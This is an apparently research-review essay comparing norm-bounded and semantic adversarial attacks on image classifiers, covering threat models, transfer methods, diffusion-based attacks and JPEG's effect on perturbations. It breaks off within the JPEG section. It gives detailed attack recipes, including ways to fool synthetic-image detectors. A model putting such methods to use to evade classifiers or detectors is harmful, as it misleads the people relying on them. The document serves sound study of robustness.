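# Transferability and Defence Robustness of Adversarial Examples: Semantic and Norm-Bounded Attacks Compared

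## Adversarial examples, threat models and transfer

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the colour values of an image and return one label from a fixed list, such as "golf cart" or "ostrich". These classifiers are now almost always neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, a score that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss until the label changes.

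Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, output a label of their choosing. Changes that are hard to see made it label a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches. The examples also worked on networks not used to make them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, examples made for one small model caused errors on another at rates from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. Random noise caused far fewer errors. Examples made on a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a network with two layers of 100, while random noise of larger average size caused no errors.

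*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter mostly because their effects add up. Take a model that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average magnitude of the weights. Each value changes by only ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of values, and images have many. Random noise does not build up in this way because its effects on the sum tend to cancel.

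A norm-bounded attack must keep the altered image within a fixed distance of the original. A semantic attack drops that limit and changes a property that a person would recognise, such as the image's colour, texture or content. In one example from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, by Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), recolouring a grey road blue made a classifier label the scene as a tench, a kind of fish, though a car was still clearly visible. They concede that this version of their attack produces unrealistic colours, and most of their design work goes into making the colours natural again.

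### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the tester's criteria. Testers usually set these out in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the same three attributes, among others.

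The attacker's goal is either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), which is harder to achieve. For images, the attacker's capabilities are mostly the changes they may make to the picture. These changes must be limited because, as *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out, the attacker could otherwise destroy the picture's content, and the resulting misclassification would be unremarkable.

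It is much less obvious how far an attacker should be allowed to change an input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lays out a range of options: changes that no human could detect, changes that preserve the content, inputs that only have to look unsuspicious, and no constraint at all. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need a strictly undetectable change, but found no compelling example. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a border around the picture. This is a reasonable argument for studying semantic attacks, but it doesn't show that they are stronger than norm-bounded ones.

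Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel value affects the loss. In a transfer attack, the attacker has only a substitute, called the surrogate model, makes the examples on that, and sends them to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strict version, in which the attacker has no access to the target's weights and never queries it while making the examples. Attackers who may query the target and adjust to its outputs form a separate class. Transferability is how often examples made on the surrogate also fool the target.

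Success rates can differ greatly between these settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a basic iterative norm-bounded attack on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time. Attacks built for transfer do better, but a white-box success rate is still a poor predictor of success against an unseen model.

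An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Carlini and colleagues include this knowledge in their definition of "white-box", which requires full knowledge of the system, whereas Wang and colleagues define the word by access to the target model. Treating knowledge of the defence and access to the model separately is clearer, since an attacker can have either without the other. Suppose a website compresses every upload. An attacker who knows about the compression but has never seen the site's classifier can make examples on a surrogate with the compression step included, and that attack is both adaptive and transfer-based. Another attacker might have the classifier's weights but not know that a denoiser processes its inputs.

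Carlini and colleagues consider testing a defence only against uninformed attackers to be of very limited use, citing the old security principle that a system should stay safe even when the attacker knows how it works. An attacker who has the model's weights may still fail to find its weak points. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes defences that deny the attacker a useful gradient (the information about which way to change each pixel), so that white-box attacks fail while examples made on other models still succeed. When a defence scores better against the better-informed attacker, Gilmer and colleagues take it as a sign that the white-box attack was carried out badly.

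Success rates are therefore hard to carry from one threat model to another, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes about attacks in general. An early semantic attack shows how much the rates can differ. One digit classifier had a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that attacks changing pixels by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, would succeed at most 5.8% of the time. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generated new digits from scratch that the classifier got wrong, and human labellers read 88.8% of them as the intended digit. As Song and colleagues stressed, the certificate was still valid because it did not cover such inputs.

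### Two problem statements, one of them unfinished

Write *x* for the original image, *y* for its true label, *f* for the classifier and *L* for the loss. The norm-bounded attacker solves

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The bars denote the size of the change. Under the L-infinity norm, this is the largest change to any single value; under the L2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is often given in pixel levels out of 255 because ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels. Solving the problem exactly is usually intractable, so attacks approximate it, but checking the constraint takes one subtraction per value. The formula relies on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the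 old label still applies without a person checking it.

The semantic attacker's problem looks similar on paper:

$$\text{find } x' \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \ne y, \quad h(x') = y, \quad x' \in N .$$

Here *h*(*x′*) is the label that a person would give the altered image, and *N* is the set of images that look natural. Neither has an agreed formula, and even *h* needs a convention. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) takes the human label of the clean starting image as the truth. This is safe for faint noise but much less safe when an attacker recolours the image, because a person may label a lime turned yellow as a lemon. Song and colleagues therefore paid five people to label each generated image and used the majority label.

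The literature is divided on *N*. Song and colleagues require images that look realistic to humans. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) accepts an unrealistic picture as long as its class is recognisable. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that allows any unambiguous input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. The same attack could succeed under one of these rules and fail under another.

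Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, criticise this imprecision and offer a stricter definition for attacks that start from an existing image. The model must classify the original correctly and the altered image incorrectly, while people must give both the same label. When people rate how modified the images look, the average ratings for altered and original images must also differ by no more than a set tolerance, which is 0.2 in their study. This definition is testable, but each test requires a new panel of human raters, and an attacker cannot compute whether an image meets the definition while making it.

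Researchers have looked for an automatic substitute for human judgements of image similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets the attack budget in LPIPS, a distance that compares the activity two images produce inside a neural network, with weights fitted to those judgements. A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that no pixel norm fits human perception, and neither do several common alternatives, including distances between a deep network's internal representations. That finding calls for some caution about LPIPS. It doesn't necessarily apply to LPIPS, which has the extra fitting step, but any such substitute still only approximates human judgement.

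Many papers call semantic attacks "unrestricted", which can be confusing. Under Song and colleagues' definition, every norm-bounded example is also unrestricted, because a tiny change that fools the model meets the looser conditions. Some unrestricted attacks also have a budget. The attack in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) caps how far the attacker may scale certain style statistics inside a network, but does not limit how far the pixels change. Semantic attacks all lack a small limit in pixel space.

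### A worked example of size

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, so 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in all. Put each on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. If the attacker spends the whole budget on every value, the L2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{16}{255} \approx 24.3 ,$$

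and no change within the budget can be longer than that.

If no value hits the top of the scale, adding 0.2 to every value lightens the picture roughly as a longer exposure would. This change has an L2 length of √150,528 × 0.2, or about 77.6, and an L-infinity size of 0.2, or 51/255. Both are more than three times what the budget allows. Yet the result may still look like an ordinary photograph, while a pattern of plus and minus 16 levels scattered over a clear sky may be visible as grain.

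| Change to the image | L-infinity size | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by the full budget | 16/255 | about 24.3 |
| Every value raised by 0.2 | 51/255 | about 77.6 |

Changes other than brightness can also be subtle to a person but large in any of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues note that this is true of shifting most images sideways by one pixel. They also reproduce a set of pictures that look wildly different from one another, although all are the same L2 distance from an original. So a semantic attack may be hard to notice despite a huge pixel distance, and a norm-bounded attack may be noticeable even within its budget.

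### Fooling an unseen model and surviving the trip

Comparisons of norm-bounded and semantic attacks tend to conflate transfer with robustness to preprocessing. An adversarial example transfers if it fools a model the attacker had no access to, and it is robust to preprocessing if it still works after the image has been processed on the way to the model. Suppose attack A fools an unseen classifier on 80 out of 100 images and attack B on 45, but after JPEG compression each succeeds on 40. Reporting only the final 40 would hide that A transfers better and that compression removes half of A's successes but only a ninth of B's.

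Image processing may be a deliberate defence or a routine part of handling pictures online. Input preprocessing applies a fixed or random operation, such as JPEG compression or resizing, before the classifier receives the image. Purification rebuilds the image with a learned model, such as a denoiser or a diffusion model (a type of image generator), to try to remove the adversarial change. Adversarial training instead trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, without altering the input image. In an early digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Synthetic-image detectors, a different type of target, classify pictures as either real or generated or manipulated by AI. An attacker usually wants them to classify a fake as real.

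Papers disagree on whether unrestricted or norm-bounded attacks transfer better. *IDATA* (2026), which proposes a semantic attack, says unrestricted attacks transfer better and attributes the limited transfer of early norm-bounded methods to overfitting to the surrogate and sensitivity to common preprocessing. Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote nearly the reverse, that most unrestricted attacks transfer less well, though they added that norm-bounded attacks often need a budget large enough to be visible before they transfer satisfactorily. The two claims may concern different attacks, since Liu and colleagues had in mind mainly white-box designs that try to minimise visible change, while *IDATA* describes methods built for transfer. Both claims also come from the background sections of papers promoting a new attack, and neither rests on a comparison in which the two families' changes were equally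 visible.

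## How norm-bounded and semantic attacks are built

Most attacks in both families run the same loop. The attacker computes the surrogate's loss on the current image, works out which small change would raise the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. Norm-bounded attacks adjust the pixel values directly, while semantic attacks usually adjust something that determines them, such as the settings of a colour filter or the compressed code that an image generator turns into a picture.

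### Climbing the gradient within a budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step and moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient, ∇ₓL, holds one number per pixel value: the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

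$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here Π projects the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. Under the L-infinity norm, this is clipping. If a value began at 100 out of 255 and the budget is 16, anything above 116 is reset to 116. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, so a value that moves in the same direction every time ends exactly at the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, usually with a random starting point inside the budget.

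In the L2 version, the attacker divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking signs, then moves a distance α in that direction. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection scales the whole change down to length ε. An L2 attacker can therefore concentrate most of the change in a few pixels that strongly affect the model's output. The L-infinity limit rules this out because it caps the change to each value separately.

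Taking more steps makes the attack stronger on the surrogate but often weaker on other models. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation, mainly for defended targets. They argue that optimising one image against one model ties the result closely to the image regions that drive that model's prediction and to its gradient at that point. Their heat maps show that ordinary classifiers rely on similar regions, while defended ones rely on different regions. The usual remedies all replace the gradient at a single point with an average.

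**Momentum** averages over past steps. The attacker keeps a running total *g* of the gradients and follows its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}) \big\}.$$

The factor μ sets how much of the old total survives each step, and dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps one large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are 3, −1 and 2, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and up, for a net gain of one step. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the value goes up three times. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the rationale that steadier directions help the attack get past weak local maxima, points where the surrogate's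 loss peaks only slightly. Such peaks are likely to be quirks of one model. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced the method as MI-FGSM, extends it to L2 budgets and notes that any iterative attack can use it, as several semantic attacks do.

**Input diversity** randomly transforms the image given to the surrogate. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), the attacker shrinks or enlarges the image to a random size with probability *p* at each step, pads it with zeros at random positions, and computes the gradient through that operation. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions, which makes it harder to exploit the exact alignment between the pixels and the surrogate's filters. At *p* = 0 the attack is plain I-FGSM. At *p* = 1 the surrogate never receives the untransformed image, and the attack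 tends to succeed much more often on other models but less often on the surrogate. In the paper's tests, resizing with padding transferred better than rotation or flipping.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input diversity can hurt transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, and that the resizing causes most of the harm. A comparison that uses input diversity with a robust surrogate could therefore understate how well norm-bounded attacks transfer.

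**Translation-invariant attacks** average over shifted copies of the image. Dong and colleagues pose the problem as

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, L\big(f(T_{ij}(x')), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where *T*ᵢⱼ shifts the picture by *i* pixels one way and *j* the other, and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction give 21 × 21 = 441 copies, so a direct solution would need 441 gradients per step. Dong and colleagues get by with one. They assume that a small shift barely affects the classifier, so that the gradient at a shifted copy is nearly the same as at the original. The gradient of the whole sum is then the original gradient, shifted back by each amount, weighted and added up. That operation is a convolution of the gradient with a fixed grid of weights *W*, which is what blurring software does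 to a photograph. The one-step version becomes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Researchers have compared flat, linearly declining and Gaussian weights for blurring the gradient. After blurring, the gradient values at neighbouring pixels mostly share a sign, so the attack changes the image in patches instead of speckle, within the same budget.

Wang and colleagues describe many other variants. NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would carry the image. VMI-FGSM corrects the gradient using its average over nearby images, and EMI-FGSM averages the gradient over points sampled along the previous direction. RAP adds the small change that would hurt the attack most before computing the gradient, which steers the search towards regions where the loss stays high at nearby points too. PI-FGSM takes larger steps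 and spreads whatever exceeds the budget over surrounding pixels. Other attacks use several surrogates at once, change how gradients flow back through the surrogate, or try to disrupt its intermediate features instead of raising its final loss.

Another approach is to do the optimisation in advance. The attacker uses the surrogate's loss to train a second network, a generator, that takes a clean image and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the L-infinity limit. After training, each new image needs only one pass through the generator. Because the same weights must work for thousands of images, training probably discourages changes that depend on the exact pixels of any one image. The perturbations are often smooth, repeating patterns that cover the whole image, although no pixel value changes by more than it could under I-FGSM.

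### Colour, texture and shape

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier semantic attacks by whether they alter shape, texture or colour. Attacks that edit named attributes form a fourth group, and attacks that search inside an image generator, possibly altering several properties together, form a fifth.

Shape attacks bend the image by optimising a field of small displacements, one per location, so that edges and outlines shift slightly. Colour attacks are more common in this literature, and *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces how they developed. The earliest, Semantic Adversarial Examples (SAE), converts the image to a colour space with separate channels for hue, saturation and brightness. It then shifts the whole picture's hue by one random amount and its saturation by another, so the attack varies only two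 numbers.

ReColorAdv changes an image by applying a function that maps each colour to a new one, in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people. Pixels of the same colour all receive the same new colour, so the attack cannot add speckle to a uniformly coloured wall. ReColorAdv also keeps the colour shifts relatively small. ACE uses a simpler filter that adjusts each of the three colour channels separately with a piecewise-linear curve.

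Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring attack, cAdv, uses a network trained to colour grey photographs from their lightness channel, a sparse set of colour hints and a mask marking where the hints apply. In the natural-looking version, the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and optimises the hints and mask until the classifier outputs the chosen wrong class. The colours tend to vary smoothly because the network has learned to follow object boundaries.

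To avoid unrealistic colours such as blue roads, Bhattad and colleagues group the image's colours into eight clusters and measure how uncertain the colouring network is about each. Low uncertainty means that the colour varies little in real life, as with grey asphalt. They take 50 starting hints from the true colours of the four least uncertain clusters, which keeps those regions close to their original colours while letting others, such as an umbrella, change. More hints keep the image closer to the original, but using 500 makes the optimisation harder and often produces unrealistic colours.

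Their texture attack, tAdv, adjusts pixels directly, with no norm limit. It borrows texture from a second image, chosen from the target class for having features close to those of the victim image. A Gram matrix describes the texture: for each pair of feature maps in a classification network, it multiplies their values at every location and sums the products, and so records which features occur together but not where. tAdv compares features across adjacent layers, which Bhattad and colleagues found more natural-looking than comparing within a layer. The attacker minimises

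$$\alpha \, L_{\text{texture}} + \beta \, L_{\text{class}},$$

with weights of 250 and 0.001 in the main experiments, so most of the push comes from the texture term. Nothing in this objective holds the content in place. The attacker limits the damage by stopping after 14 optimisation steps.

ColorFool divides an image into labelled segments to decide where to recolour it. According to Yuan and colleagues, it limits changes to sky, water, plants and people, where odd colours would stand out, and lets other segments change freely. It then repeatedly tries random colours without using the surrogate's gradient. Yuan and colleagues object that ColorFool's designers chose the protected categories by intuition, and their own attack uses data in place of that judgement.

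### Natural Color Fool, step by step

Natural Color Fool starts with a library of realistic colours. Yuan and colleagues collect the colour palettes that occur in each of 150 categories in ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which every region has a label. They cluster each category's palettes into 20 sets and draw one distribution at random from each set, because averaging within a set might give a colour mixture that no real object has. The library holds 150 × 20 = 3,000 distributions.

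The attacker first uses a segmentation model to label the regions of a photograph. The attacker then draws one library distribution for each category present and mixes them, in proportion to the area each category covers, into a target palette *H* for the whole image. If half the image is mountain, half of *H* comes from a palette of real mountains.

The next step moves the photograph's colours onto that palette. Treat each pixel as a point with three coordinates in CIELab, a colour space with one lightness and two colour axes. Let μₓ be the average colour of the photograph and Σₓ its covariance, a 3 by 3 table of how the coordinates vary together. Let μ_H and Σ_H be the same quantities for the target palette. The new colour of each pixel is

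$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad \text{with } T \text{ chosen so that } T \Sigma_x T^{\top} = \Sigma_H .$$

The 3 by 3 matrix *T* stretches and turns the cloud of colours until its spread matches that of the palette. Many matrices would do this. Yuan and colleagues use the one from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at least cost:

$$T = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_x^{1/2}\,\Sigma_H\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}.$$

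With one colour coordinate instead of three, *T* is the palette's standard deviation divided by the photograph's. If the photograph has mean 40 and standard deviation 10, and the palette has mean 60 and standard deviation 20, then *T* = 2, and a pixel at 45 becomes 2 × (45 − 40) + 60 = 70.

The attacker makes 50 such recolourings from 50 random palettes, then uses the surrogate for the first time to select the one with the highest adversarial loss. Yuan and colleagues measure this loss as the surrogate's score for the highest-scoring wrong class minus its score for the true class.

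A local search, called neighbourhood search, then starts from the winning matrix *T* and looks for a matrix *T*′ that raises the loss further, with no entry differing from *T* by more than 0.2. It uses MI-FGSM, the momentum attack described above, with 15 steps and μ = 0.6, but changes the nine entries of the matrix instead of pixels. In the one-coordinate example, the pixel at 45 could end anywhere between 69 and 71. The attacker runs the whole procedure ten times from new random palettes and keeps the best result, using a total of 500 trial recolourings and 150 gradient steps per image.

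Although the segments shape the palette, the final formula applies a single matrix to every pixel, so two pixels that start with the same colour also end with the same colour, even if one belongs to a car and the other to the sky. For a 224 by 224 image, the gradient search therefore adjusts nine numbers, while I-FGSM adjusts 150,528. With so few numbers to adjust, the search is less able to fit the fine details of one surrogate, which could plausibly help the attack transfer, but such a small search space could equally contain no successful attack.

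### Editing attributes

Some attacks change a property that people can name. Yuan and colleagues describe two examples. SemanticAdv uses a face-editing model to change features such as how far the mouth is open. AdvCam uses style transfer to make a traffic sign look rusty, which hides the adversarial change.

*SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to diffusion models. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. At each step, a network called a U-Net predicts the noise to remove. SemDiff edits the U-Net's deepest layer, where features describe content more than pixels. For each attribute, such as "smiling", the attacker trains a small network to shift those features so that the image changes in the direction from "face" to "smiling face", as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well images and text match. The attacker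 then optimises the weights of several attributes together and penalises large weights, so that the attack combines many slight changes instead of making one obvious change.

SemDiff starts from random noise instead of a given photograph, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. In one example, a classifier labels a generated dog as a cat after SemDiff gives it slightly more catlike fur, slightly more pointed ears and a slightly shorter snout. As with the lime turned yellow, large enough changes would make the new label correct, so Dai and colleagues add a second classifier to keep the image in its original class.

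### Searching inside a diffusion model

Most recent semantic attacks start from a real photograph and search the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A latent is a compressed version of an image. An encoder produces it, the diffusion process works on it, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) summarises the common method. The attacker runs the denoising process backwards to find the noise that would produce the photograph, perturbs that noise, and runs the process forwards again.

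The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) of Chen and colleagues follows this recipe closely. First, a captioning model writes a description of the photograph *x*. Then the attacker applies DDIM inversion. DDIM samples from a diffusion model without adding fresh randomness, so its steps can run approximately in reverse. Reversing all *T* steps turns the photograph's latent *z*₀ into a noisy latent *z*_T.

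Running forwards from *z*_T should give back the photograph, but small errors creep in at each step, and Stable Diffusion's usual settings magnify them. At each step the U-Net makes one noise prediction with the caption and one with an empty caption, and the sampler combines them as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w \cdot \epsilon_{\text{caption}} + (1 - w) \cdot \epsilon_{\text{empty}}, \qquad w = 7.5 .$$

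A weight of 7.5 amplifies the difference between the two, including any errors in it. The attacker compensates by adjusting the numerical code of the empty caption at every step until the forward path matches the recorded backward path. The reconstruction is then accurate, and the attack itself can begin.

The attacker now looks for a small shift δ of the noisy latent that makes the regenerated picture fool the surrogate. If Ω stands for the full denoising process and the decoder, the problem is

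$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x'), y) - 0.1 \cdot \operatorname{MSE}(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa, \;\; x' = \Omega(z_T + \delta).$$

MSE, the mean squared pixel difference, penalises large changes to the image. The limit κ applies to the latent, so it does not directly limit how much any pixel can change.

Computing the gradient of this objective exactly would mean working back through every denoising step, which Chen and colleagues found to exhaust memory. They use a shortcut called the skip gradient. In a diffusion model, a noisy latent is a weighted sum of the clean latent and noise *n*:

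$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, n .$$

Solving for *z*₀ and treating *n* as fixed gives a rate of change of 1/√α_t, which is about 14.58 at the noisiest step. This constant replaces the chain of derivatives. The approximation is crude because the U-Net's noise prediction changes with the latent, but the size of the constant hardly matters because the update divides the gradient by its own magnitude and then takes signs. In practice, the attacker pushes the noise in the direction that the surrogate's gradient would push the finished picture.

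The attack again uses the MI-FGSM update, which accumulates momentum, steps in the direction of its sign, and projects δ back within the bound κ. A final function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Because the decoder has learned from photographs, the regenerated image may differ from the original in texture, colour and small shapes at the same time.

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffAttack, which adds two terms to the loss. The first uses cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image is linked to each word of the caption. It spreads the class name's links evenly over the image, on the theory that a change which also confuses the diffusion model will confuse other classifiers. The second keeps the self-attention maps, which capture layout, close to those of an unaltered copy. DiffAttack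 inverts the image only partway, because a fully noisy latent gives more room for the attack but distorts the image badly. In the paper's tests, attacks that perturbed the caption's embedding instead of the latent transferred poorly.

In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target model itself. The attack starts from random noise instead of inverting an image. After each denoising step, the attacker runs a short PGD attack with an L2 limit below the amount of noise that the diffusion model handles at that point, so later steps can remove conspicuous changes. To stay near a given photograph, the attacker computes a heat map of the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision and blends a noised copy of the original back into them. The main object therefore stays largely intact, and most of the change is in the background.

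In this design, a small change to the noisy latent can produce a quite different image. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 are mostly meant to fix this weakness.

- HAM, the attack in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, replaces the single push with a small one at every denoising step. After each push it resets the mean and variance of the latent to those of the clean latent at the same step.
- Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, first trains a small set of extra weights on the one photograph, so that the model reproduces it even from a disturbed latent. Only then does it search the latent, with momentum and a fixed limit, and with random padding and resizing of the pictures that the surrogate receives. To save memory without the skip gradient, one version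 stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest.
- TRAIL, from Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, updates the U-Net's own weights for each photograph, using a loss that rewards both a wrong label and closeness to the original. It then adds noise to the photograph and denoises it with the altered model, while the surrogate's gradient steers each step. More added noise makes a stronger attack but a less faithful picture.

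Many of these techniques come from norm-bounded attacks. Jiang and colleagues say that earlier diffusion attacks moved the strategy of norm-bounded attacks from pixel space to latent space, and their own attack also borrows input diversity. So when a diffusion attack beats plain I-FGSM on an unseen model, some of the gain may come from momentum and resizing, which a norm-bounded attacker could use too.

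### Where the families overlap

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTA, which searches a latent space under a soft pixel budget. LTA uses Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder without the denoising. The attacker encodes the photograph and optimises the latent to raise the surrogate's loss, with a penalty whenever a decoded pixel value differs from the original by more than 16/255, a common budget for norm-bounded attacks.

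LTA averages the loss over four random combinations of resizing, interpolation and cropping at each of its 150 steps, and blurs the change to the latent every ten steps. The resulting perturbations are smooth, with most of their energy in low frequencies, so they vary gradually across the image. This is partly because the latent is small. For a 256 × 256 image, it has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 values, compared with 196,608 pixel values.

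However, the budget is a soft limit, enforced only by a penalty. Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty because clipping the decoded pixels and encoding them again would not preserve the latent's structure. Individual values can still exceed the limit, and because the penalty averages the excess over all pixel values, a few large violations add little to it. Strictly, LTA is a norm-bounded attack only for outputs that stay within the limit. AdvDiffuser's limits are looser still, because it bounds the L2 norm of each step but not of the final image.

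Some norm-bounded attacks also resemble semantic ones. Translation-invariant attacks and trained generators produce patches or broad patterns while keeping every value within ε. Xue and colleagues argue that a norm limit is in effect an assumption about which perturbations are likely, and that it ignores image features, so an ordinary attack transfers only if two models happen to share weaknesses. They argue that a generative model would supply a better assumption, drawn from real images. The argument fits I-FGSM well, but blurring the gradient, as translation-invariant attacks do, also favours some shapes of change over others without a generative model.

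The families therefore differ in both the size and the shape of the pixel change, and a comparison can separate the two. The placements below are approximate. Most diffusion attacks have no strict pixel budget and alter coarse and fine detail together, so they do not fit in one column.

| | Fine-grained change | Smooth or large-scale change |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel budget | I-FGSM, MI-FGSM | Translation-invariant attacks, trained generators, LTA (soft budget) |
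| No small pixel budget | tAdv | SAE, ReColorAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool |

Natural Color Fool makes larger and smoother changes than I-FGSM, so comparing the two attacks can't show which property causes a difference in transfer. Comparing I-FGSM with its translation-invariant version at the same ε changes only the smoothness.

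## What JPEG, resizing and purification remove from an image

The size and smoothness of a change also affect how much of it survives when a website or a defender processes the image. Processing can weaken an attack by erasing part of the change, or by moving or recolouring the picture enough that the model no longer responds as the attacker planned, even if most of the change survives.

### JPEG compression at quality 75

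A JPEG encoder converts the red, green and blue values to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from completely flat to a fine checkerboard. The discrete cosine transform gives the strength of each pattern, called its coefficient:

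$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\, C(u)\, C(v) \sum_{i=0}^{7} \sum_{j=0}^{7} s(i,j) \cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16} .$$

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the pixel value minus 128, *u* and *v* give how quickly the pattern varies in each direction, and *C* is 1/√2 at zero and 1 otherwise. The transform itself loses nothing. The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size *q* and rounds to a whole number. The decoder can only multiply that number by *q* again:

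$$\hat{F}(u,v) = q(u,v) \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{q(u,v)}\right).$$

At quality 75, the standard brightness table uses a step of 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest pattern, because people notice errors in average brightness more easily than errors in fine detail.

The flat pattern's coefficient is eight times the block's average. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels therefore raises it by 80, which is exactly ten steps, and the shift survives. The finest pattern behaves very differently. A coefficient of *F* produces a pattern that peaks at about 0.24*F* levels, so an attacker who adds the finest pattern to a block that contained almost none of it gets these results:

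| Peak before compression | Coefficient | Coefficient after rounding | Peak after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | about 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 levels | about 33 | 50 | about 12 levels |
| 16 levels | about 67 | 50 | about 12 levels |

JPEG compression erases the 4-level pattern completely but strengthens the 8-level pattern. The cut-off is a peak of about 6 levels, where the coefficient reaches half a quantisation step.

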